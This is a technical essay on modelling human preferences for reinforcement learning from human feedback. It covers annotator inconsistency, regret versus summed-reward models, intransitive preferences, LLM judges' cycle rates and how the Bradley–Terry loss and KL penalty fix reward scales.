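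The paper examines two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0. Across pairs of prompts the researchers judged equivalent, 70.8 per cent of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7 per cent differed by more than 30.

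Such errors don't seem to cancel out, because the less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of this might be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

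Someone whose use of a rating scale drifts may still reliably order two responses shown side by side. But ratings and comparisons can disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people chose one option over another and then gave a higher number to the one they had rejected. In such cases, the answer format determines which response gets the label "chosen".

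Lambert writes that nobody has properly studied how subtle changes to an interface affect the people using it. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six answer formats with 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour-corrected images. All six formats had an "I don't know" button. The researchers recommend showing several items at once and letting people both rank them and set the distances between them.

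### Rankings without intensities

Annotators compare finished responses and almost never compare gambles, so even perfectly consistent answers give only a ranking. They don't show how much better one response is than another, which is needed to calculate the average reward of a gamble. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a risk that pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet an annotator who sees only the outcomes ranks them the same way in both cases.

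The Bradley–Terry model infers the differences in reward between outcomes from how often people choose one over another, so it relies on people sometimes choosing the worse outcome. If an annotator never made a mistake, their choices would show only how the outcomes rank.

A record of wins doesn't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while model B improves the style of two other answers by 0.2 each. Model B wins on two prompts out of three. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always pick the model the developer would prefer, because the same record of wins can fit developers who want different models.

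Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better response. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that it took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. A model trained on these payments predicted held-out payments with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on the choices. The comparison favours the first model, because only that model was trained on payments. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's figures by their standard deviation, which corrects for some labellers being freer with money but also removes any real difference in how much they care. Still, the payments contain information that ordinary labels don't, and collecting it takes little extra time.

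### Comparing parts of a task

When people compare clips, or segments, of a longer task, they have to judge something unfinished. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the reward inside each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination. Two vans start five moves away. The first drives two moves towards the destination and the second drives two moves away from it. Both segments add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. Now let V be the best return available from a position, so that V is −5 at the start. The regret of a segment is

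regret = V(start) − [ sum of rewards + V(end) ]

The first van ends three moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If choices follow the logistic function of the difference in regret, 98 per cent of people pick the first van. Knox and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a similar pair of segments and expect readers to agree.

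When outcomes depend on chance, the model compares the expected return of each action with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect how it rates the action. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high summed reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a driving game on a 10-by-10 grid. They described the rewards as dollars. An ordinary move cost $1, reaching the destination paid $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and everyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

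Each model's score was its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Random guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 per cent, so the regret model predicts people's answers better, but neither model predicts them well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more.

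Rewards learned under either model led to near-optimal driving when there was enough data. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, the rewards learned under the summed-reward model led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

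Knox and colleagues also ask whether each preference model is identifiable. A model is identifiable if, after infinitely many comparisons of every possible pair of segments, every reward that best fits the answers has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

"Models of human preference for learning reward functions" proves that the regret model is identifiable. Segments with zero regret rank above all others and contain exactly the optimal actions, so the optimal actions can be identified from the ranking. Given a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble with even chances of a prize or −10, an annotator who judges by regret ranks the sure 0 above both outcomes of the gamble when the prize is 9, and below both when it is 11.

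The summed-reward model is not identifiable in general, even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly, for a reward of −3, or by a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, and worse if each has a reward of −2. Someone who compares single steps without error ranks a detour step above the direct exit in both cases, so their answers don't show which route is better. Single-step comparisons also can't identify the discount, because they contain no later reward to discount.

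These theorems assume that people answer according to the model in question. This is a demanding assumption for regret, because the annotator has to know how good the best available behaviour is. In the gamble, the annotator has to know the odds and have already worked out the right choice. The regret model can recover the optimal policy partly because it assumes that the annotator can recognise that policy.

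### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

The summed-reward model has another limitation. Even if people make mistakes exactly as it assumes, no number of comparisons between segments of equal length can distinguish rewards that differ by the same amount at every step. Suppose two three-step segments have total rewards of −3 and −4. The model gives the first a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 3 and 2, but the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 73 per cent.

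The constant doesn't change which policy is best if every episode has the same length, but it can reverse the goal if lengths vary, as in the maze where adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step made it best never to leave.

Christiano and colleagues knew that their data did not determine this constant, and they shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of zero. When episodes vary in length, that shift sets the value of continuing an episode without regard to what people want.

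Knox and colleagues suggest a partial repair: treat an ended episode as continuing with steps worth exactly 0. A segment that ends after one step then counts as one real step and two empty ones. Adding a constant c to the reward for each real step raises this segment's total by c, and raises the total of a segment with three real steps by 3c. Comparisons between the two therefore provide information about c. Without this repair, the summed-reward model performed very badly in their grid worlds where episodes could end early.

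This problem could arise for an agent that receives a learned score at every step and decides when to stop, but not for a chatbot whose whole episode is one response.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Learning a reward from comparisons often works even when people judge by regret and developers assume they judge by summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Both models of preference apply the logistic function to a difference between two sums, and differ only in whether they sum reward or regret. When people judge by regret, the network therefore learns each action's optimal advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The developer then trains an agent on that advantage as if it were a reward.

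For the van, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. An agent that maximises the sum of these advantages still drives straight to the destination. In general, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the best possible return is 0 everywhere and the optimal policies stay the same. The discount no longer matters, and learning gets faster because each action's advantage already includes its long-term consequences.

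A learned advantage contains errors, however, and one can be the constant from the previous section. A van that drives one move away and one move back gets −2 + 0 = −2. If the network's output is too high by 1.1 everywhere, the same loop earns −2 + 2 × 1.1 = 0.2, and the van can gain points forever by repeating it. If every loop loses points, the agent heads for an ending even in tasks where it should continue.

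Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared treating the advantage as a reward with choosing the action with the highest advantage, which adding a constant cannot change. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop predicted which would do better. In the other two, both methods performed almost perfectly. The mistake is usually harmless, but they warn against relying on that, because the bias towards or against ending a task is arbitrary.

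The same reasoning applies to language models. The usual one-step set-up ignores a response's effect on later turns, which is the same as setting the discount to 0. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because the labeller has already taken the later turns into account. The code is identical either way, so whether the training is right depends on what labellers had in mind when they chose. Labellers are judging by something like advantage if they prefer a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer two turns later, but not if they prefer whichever response is more useful by itself.

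### Changing the people to fit the model

The wording of a question can change the answer, so a developer could choose wording that suits the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", the summed-reward group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They also tried showing people each segment's summed reward or regret, and training people to calculate one of the two.

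| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, labelling in another | 10 | Yes | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. There was also less room for a shift toward regret, because the control group already judged by something close to it. The regret model fitted the control group's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted the answers of people trained to use summed reward. This supports the 2022 finding, although much of the same team ran both studies, and participants in both were taught the rewards beforehand.

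People trained to use summed reward followed that model closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to comparatively poor driving, which the researchers attribute to the model's identifiability problems. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people count luck as well as decisions, but the question significantly shifted answers towards regret, which excludes luck.

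Other researchers have instead changed what people compare or the model of how they judge it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites Knox's results as a reason to compare whole trajectories, which have no later steps for people to consider. However, a single label for a long trajectory doesn't show which step was good. *SP3O* (2026) keeps the segments and assumes that people judge them by what would follow under the policy they are watching. The annotator then has to predict what this agent will do next, but doesn't need to know the best possible behaviour.

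The dispute over the summed-reward and regret models hardly matters for single responses, because the two models agree when both options start from the same state and end the episode. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks, though they don't yet know of any widespread use of multi-turn comparisons in training.

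## Testing whether one score can reproduce the comparisons

A fitting procedure returns one score per response for any set of comparisons, even a set that no scores could reproduce. The scores are the closest fit, but they don't show whether that fit is good, so a developer has to check the comparisons separately. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are uncommon when the judge is capable. Milder inconsistencies are more common and can change which response gets the highest score.

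### Degrees of transitivity

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response A to B, and 70 per cent prefer B to C. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three requirements for how often people should then prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three and also determines the exact percentage.

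| Condition | Rule for P(A ≻ C) | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the two | At least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry | Log-odds add along the chain | 78% |

The log-odds of a probability P are the logarithm of P/(1 − P). In the Bradley–Terry model they equal the difference between two scores, so they add:

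(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) = r_A − r_C

Adding log-odds means multiplying odds. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 and odds of 70 to 30 are about 2.33. Their product is 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 78 per cent.

If the comparisons violate only the Bradley–Terry condition, a different curve may fit them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic curve by assuming that people perceive each response's score plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution. A different error distribution gives a different curve.

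No curve that converts score gaps into probabilities can reproduce comparisons that violate strong stochastic transitivity. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is wider than the gap between A and B or between B and C. Any rule that turns wider gaps into larger probabilities must then give A over C the highest probability of the three. If weak stochastic transitivity fails, the comparisons don't even produce a ranking.

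### A clear ranking that the scores reverse

The Elo rating, which chess federations use to rank players, is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games with an obvious ranking that Elo can get wrong. The same can happen with text. Let A be a rhyming poem, B an unrhymed one, and C a copy of B with a misspelt word. Nearly everyone prefers B to C, but a small majority likes rhyme and picks A over both B and C. With 100 comparisons for each pair, the wins might be as follows.

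| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | – | 95 | 140 |
| C | 45 | 5 | – | 50 |

A beats B and C, and B beats C, so weak stochastic transitivity holds and the ranking is A, B, C. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because it requires A to beat C at least 95 per cent of the time. Additive log-odds would require 96 per cent.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses by total wins, which puts B first. The scores are about 1.33 for B, 0.89 for A and 0 for C. The win rates they imply are each wrong by 16 percentage points: 39 per cent instead of 55 for A over B, 71 instead of 55 for A over C, and 79 instead of 95 for B over C.

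B wins more comparisons overall than A only because the dataset includes C, which weakens the case for using total wins to rank B first. Adding more misspelt copies of B to the dataset would raise B's score further above A's, even though neither poem had changed.

### Consistent people whose votes form a cycle

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose that, from best to worst, Ann ranks three responses A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B (Ann and Cleo), two prefer B to C (Ann and Ben), and two prefer C to A (Ben and Cleo).

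The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. It would give the same result for three identical responses. A pairwise preference model could predict the majority's choice every time and would be right about two votes in three, while the scores do no better than a coin flip. (How to combine the votes of people who disagree is a separate question.)

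There is a limit to how strong a cycle consistent people can produce. Take the sum

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A)

Any ranking agrees with one or two of these three statements, so under a mixture of rankings their probabilities sum to between 1 and 2. For Ann, Ben and Cleo, the sum is exactly 2. If each probability were 0.8, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

The mixture test and weak stochastic transitivity can give different results. The three friends' preferences pass the mixture test but fail weak stochastic transitivity. The reverse happens if A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time each, while A beats C only 55 per cent of the time. These preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, with A ranked first and C last, but their sum is 2.25, so they fail the mixture test.

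### What experiments on people have found

In 1954 Kenneth May published an experiment in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The students preferred the first to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. As fractions of the 62 students, these three majorities sum to 2.08, but the sum could not have exceeded 2 if every student's preferences had been consistent. Seventeen of the students had circular preferences.

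All 17 went round in the same direction, which makes random error an unlikely explanation. If log-odds add, then

P(A ≻ B) · P(B ≻ C) · P(C ≻ A) = P(B ≻ A) · P(C ≻ B) · P(A ≻ C)

so errors around a score produce cycles in both directions equally often. The chance of 17 cycles all going the same way would be about 1 in 65,000. May's explanation was that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. In effect the qualities voted, with the same result as for Ann, Ben and Cleo. A language model that picks whichever response wins on more criteria could produce cycles in the same way, whereas adding up points for each criterion could not.

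Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Tversky showed the chances as shaded sectors of a wheel, which made neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. He expected people to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart, so that their preferences would form a cycle. He tested 18 students, kept the eight who showed some tendency to choose this way, and had them choose 20 times between each pair. Most of the eight produced the predicted cycle. Since Tversky designed the gambles to cause cycles and selected people prone to them, the experiment shows that cycles can happen but not how often they do.

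Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They asked whether each person might have a consistent ranking at every moment, but one that changes over time. This is the mixture test again, with one person's rankings at different times in place of three friends' rankings, and the data from many of the studies passed it. Based on such work, the review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* calls violations of transitivity "relatively scarce". *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes the same test on choices among five items, with 15 choices for each pair, and reaches the conclusion given in its title.

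Whether a person counts as intransitive can depend on the test used. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object that the study's index of intransitivity is not based on a model of choice. They reclassify the study's participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test.

Regenwetter and colleagues argue convincingly that individuals are seldom irrational, but a single score can still fail to reproduce a rational person's comparisons. Someone whose mood shifts among three rankings can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits this cycle as badly as it fits a cycle from any other cause.

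### How to test a set of comparisons

To look for cycles, a developer needs at least three responses to the same prompt and a separate judgement on each pair. Preference datasets with only two responses per prompt can't reveal a cycle. Data from annotators who rank several responses at once or grade each on a scale can't either, because pairs taken from a ranking or a set of grades are always transitive.

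Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a quick way to count cyclic triples that the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats both of the others. A response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. With n responses and one verdict per pair,

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

If four responses have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, 3 of the 4 triples have a clear winner, so one is cyclic. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest possible number of them. That number is 2 for four responses, so the coefficient here is 0.5. When judging every pair is impractical, a random sample of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate, using only the triples in which all three pairs were judged.

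To interpret a cycle rate, the developer needs to know how many cycles noise alone would produce. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, then with one vote on each pair, 22 per cent of such triples come out cyclic. Coin flips would give 25 per cent. If the two probabilities are 90 per cent, only 2 per cent of triples are cyclic. The developer can fit a one-score model, simulate many datasets from it with the same number of votes, and check whether the real data contain more cycles than the simulated data. Even then, Okahara and colleagues warn that a higher count does not always mean the preferences are further from a ranking.

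The developer can also set aside some pairs, fit a one-score model and a pairwise model to the rest, and compare how well they predict the pairs set aside. With Ann, Ben and Cleo, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69 for scores and 0.64 for pairwise probabilities. A difference on real data does not prove that cycles are responsible, because the pairwise model may be more flexible or benefit from reading both responses together.

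### Cycle rates of language models as judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares two models' answers to the same instruction. For groups of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three answers were not transitive. Judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested newer judges on sets of four responses and counted the sets in which the judge's preferences contained a cycle.

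| Judge | Unit | Share with a cycle or other violation | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Three responses | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Three responses | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four responses | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Four responses | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, by prompt | Four responses | 2.3–6.7% | 62.5% |

At most two of the four triples in a set of four can be cyclic, so at most 2.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's triples were cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than random choice. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were close in quality.

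Averaging over instructions removes most of the cycles found on single instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models. But the ranking by win rate against one fixed opponent still changed when Claude-3-Opus replaced Llama-3-70B as the opponent. NVIDIA compares every response with one fixed response, so its method could have the same problem. Comparing every pair of models and then fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

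A judge with a low cycle rate can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle. With Qwen3-32B, the prompt that gave the fewest cycles (2.3 per cent) also gave the lowest accuracy (76.8 per cent), while the prompt that gave the most cycles reached 85.7 per cent accuracy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious prompts lead the judge to declare more ties, which leaves fewer verdicts that can form a cycle.

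They attribute the cycles mainly to random error, but their noise model assumes that a true ranking exists, so they partly assume this conclusion. They also trained a model on rewards with the contradictory verdicts removed. It won 52.9 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, against 51.6 per cent for a model trained on plain win rates. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so the cycles did little harm, if any.

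Pokharel and colleagues argue that noise does not fully explain the cycles. They had three small language models compare households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, the share of cyclic triples is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of items, because most items are far apart when there are many of them. The share for the language models stayed constant as the number of items changed. However, they varied that number by drawing random subsets of the same cases, and a random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever produced the cycles. The constant share is therefore not evidence against a single score.

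Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) have stronger evidence in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

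The researchers measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. To test whether noise could explain the shortfalls, they fitted a curve that predicts each result from the gap between two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Average win rates only approximate the scores of a one-score model, so the approximation could account for part of the excess.

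Chawla and colleagues propose that the model draws one of several consistent rankings at random for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores and allowed for random answers. On pairs set aside for testing, the mixture predicted answers at least as well as a single noisy ranking did in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. Human votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas also split into several rankings. One, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, favoured protecting law-abiding people of high status.

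The extra rankings do not necessarily represent competing values. City populations have a single correct order, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Some models needed only one ranking, including Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. The mixture outperformed a single noisy ranking, but the researchers did not test a pairwise model that can represent cycles.

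With a capable judge, cycles are too rare to justify giving up a single score. They deserve more attention when the judge is weak, when the labels pool groups with opposing priorities, or when the responses are close in quality. Responses are often close in quality during training, since methods such as GRPO compare several responses from the same policy. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity are the more general concern, because they can reverse a ranking even without a cycle, as in the poem example.

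### Models that can represent cycles

A pairwise model that reads both responses together can represent any cycle, but it needs a separate reading for every pair. The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced, reads each response once and gives it a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the smallest version each response has two numbers, u and v, and the log-odds that y beats y′ are

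s(y, y′) = u(y) · v(y′) − v(y) · u(y′)

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If v is 1 for every response, the formula becomes u(y) − u(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Three responses form a cycle if their coordinates (u, v) are equally spaced around a circle centred on zero. The formula then equals the square of the radius times the sine of the angle from one response to the other, so each response beats the next one around the circle. A radius of about 0.89 reproduces the two-thirds majorities of Ann, Ben and Cleo.

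Two numbers cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all three. The fourth would need the other three to lie within half a turn of it on the same side, but responses in a cycle surround the centre. Longer lists help. Still, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed length there is some cycle that leaves no room for such a response. Their own model adds an ordinary score:

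log-odds = [ r(y) − r(y′) ] + s(y, y′)

A response that beats everything can then have a high r, whatever cycles exist among the rest.

The idea comes from a theorem that any complete table of log-odds splits uniquely into a ranked part and a cyclic part. Each response's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses. The ranked part is the differences between these scores, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting those differences from the log-odds. For the three friends, every score is zero, so the whole table is cyclic. For the poems, the cyclic part is 0.98 on every pair, running from A to B to C and back to A, even though the poems have a clear ranking. A large cyclic part therefore means that the log-odds are not additive, whether or not the preferences form a cycle.

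Huang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to find the best of several responses. The figures are average accuracies.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best General Preference Model | Ranked and cyclic parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains of 1.7 and 0.9 points over Bradley–Terry are small. Removing individual features of the new design changed the average by up to 1.1 points, and some removals improved it. The benchmark also tests whether a model can separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, which a single score could do perfectly, so the gains may come from the model's extra flexibility rather than from any cycles.

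The split model's advantage is clearer on artificial data that Huang and colleagues built to contain cycles, with one response that beat every member of each cycle. The split model learned the cycles, but the two-number General Preference Model did not. The split model was also more accurate than a four-number version of the General Preference Model.

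## Fitting a score: what the data settle and what they leave open

Most developers fit one score per response, which is often a fair approximation when the judge is capable. For now, we'll assume it is exactly right, so that every response has a true score and people choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Even then, the comparisons don't fully determine the score, and they fix its unit in a way that has little to do with how much people care about the difference between responses.

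### The loss

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller picks the response recorded as "chosen" is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If labellers answer independently, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, and the best-fitting scores are those that make the product largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. Each comparison contributes

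loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the loss in this form. Lambert and colleagues misprint the exponent as r_chosen − r_rejected. Minimising that version would give the rejected response the higher score.

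Each comparison pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite preference. That probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the preferred answer already leads by 2. If 70 of 100 labellers prefer B to A, the 70 pushes toward B balance the 30 toward A when the model gives B a 0.7 probability of being preferred. The fitted gap is therefore the log odds, log(70/30) = 0.85.

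### A free constant for every prompt

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. A developer could add 100 to every score for one prompt and subtract 7 from every score for another without changing any prediction. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. They note that earlier work fixed the constants by convention, shifting the scores to average zero.

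A recipe with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 1. The network's scores include a constant for each prompt, but no comparison tests these constants. A developer relies on them when deleting every training example with a score below 2, or when comparing average scores across topics to find a model's weak subjects. Comparing two models on the same prompts is safe because the constants cancel.

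The data fix the unit of the score. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 70 per cent into 84 per cent, which would no longer match the votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward "scale-free" because the model relies on differences between scores, but that makes only the zero arbitrary.

### The unit measures agreement

The votes fix the unit through how consistently people choose, as in the earlier example of a spelling slip that 99 people in 100 vote against. Compare that with a second prompt, where one response gives a safe dose of a medicine and the other gives ten times as much. A fifth of labellers notice the error and the rest guess, so 60 per cent pick the safe dose. The fitted gaps are

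spelling: log(99/1) = 4.60

dose: log(60/40) = 0.41

When a developer compares two models by average score, correcting the spelling slip counts eleven times as much as correcting the overdose. This would be true even if the labellers who noticed the overdose cared about it a thousand times more, because their votes would be the same, and so would the gaps between scores.

Whitfill and Slocum give two real pairs of responses that differ widely in importance. In one, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the labeller put the value of the better answer at 6.34. In the other, both correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the labeller valued the improvement at 0.13.

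They also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the network has to infer a 99 per cent vote by pooling similar pairs. If the clean response wins nearly every time two responses differ in spelling, the network learns a large gap for spelling. The size of the gap reflects how reliably a feature predicts the winner, so serious errors that labellers often miss get small gaps. If pharmacists labelled the second prompt, its gap might also rise to 4.6, but an overdose would then be penalised only as much as a spelling mistake.

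### What training does with the unit

Whether the distortion reaches the trained model depends on the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the training objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

Define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

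Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, and dividing by Z removes it. The constants that the comparisons leave open therefore do not affect the policy. Rafailov and colleagues use this fact in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The score also includes β log Z, but this term cancels because it is the same for both responses. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the assumptions about the score remain.

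Multiplying every score by k has the same effect as dividing β by k, so a value of β means little without the unit of the score. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two responses to each prompt a probability of one half. With β = 1, the trained policy makes the spelling slip 1 per cent of the time and gives the overdose 40 per cent of the time. Setting β to 0.1 raises the odds of 60 to 40 to the tenth power, and the overdose rate drops to 1.7 per cent. As β approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring response to each prompt approaches one, whatever the size of the gap between the scores.

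This supports a common defence of the method. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, which the Bradley–Terry model can do. They propose using ordinary binary classifiers instead, and compare methods in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. Their argument holds when a developer samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the best. It is weaker for training with a KL penalty, since developers keep β well above zero when they don't trust the scores.

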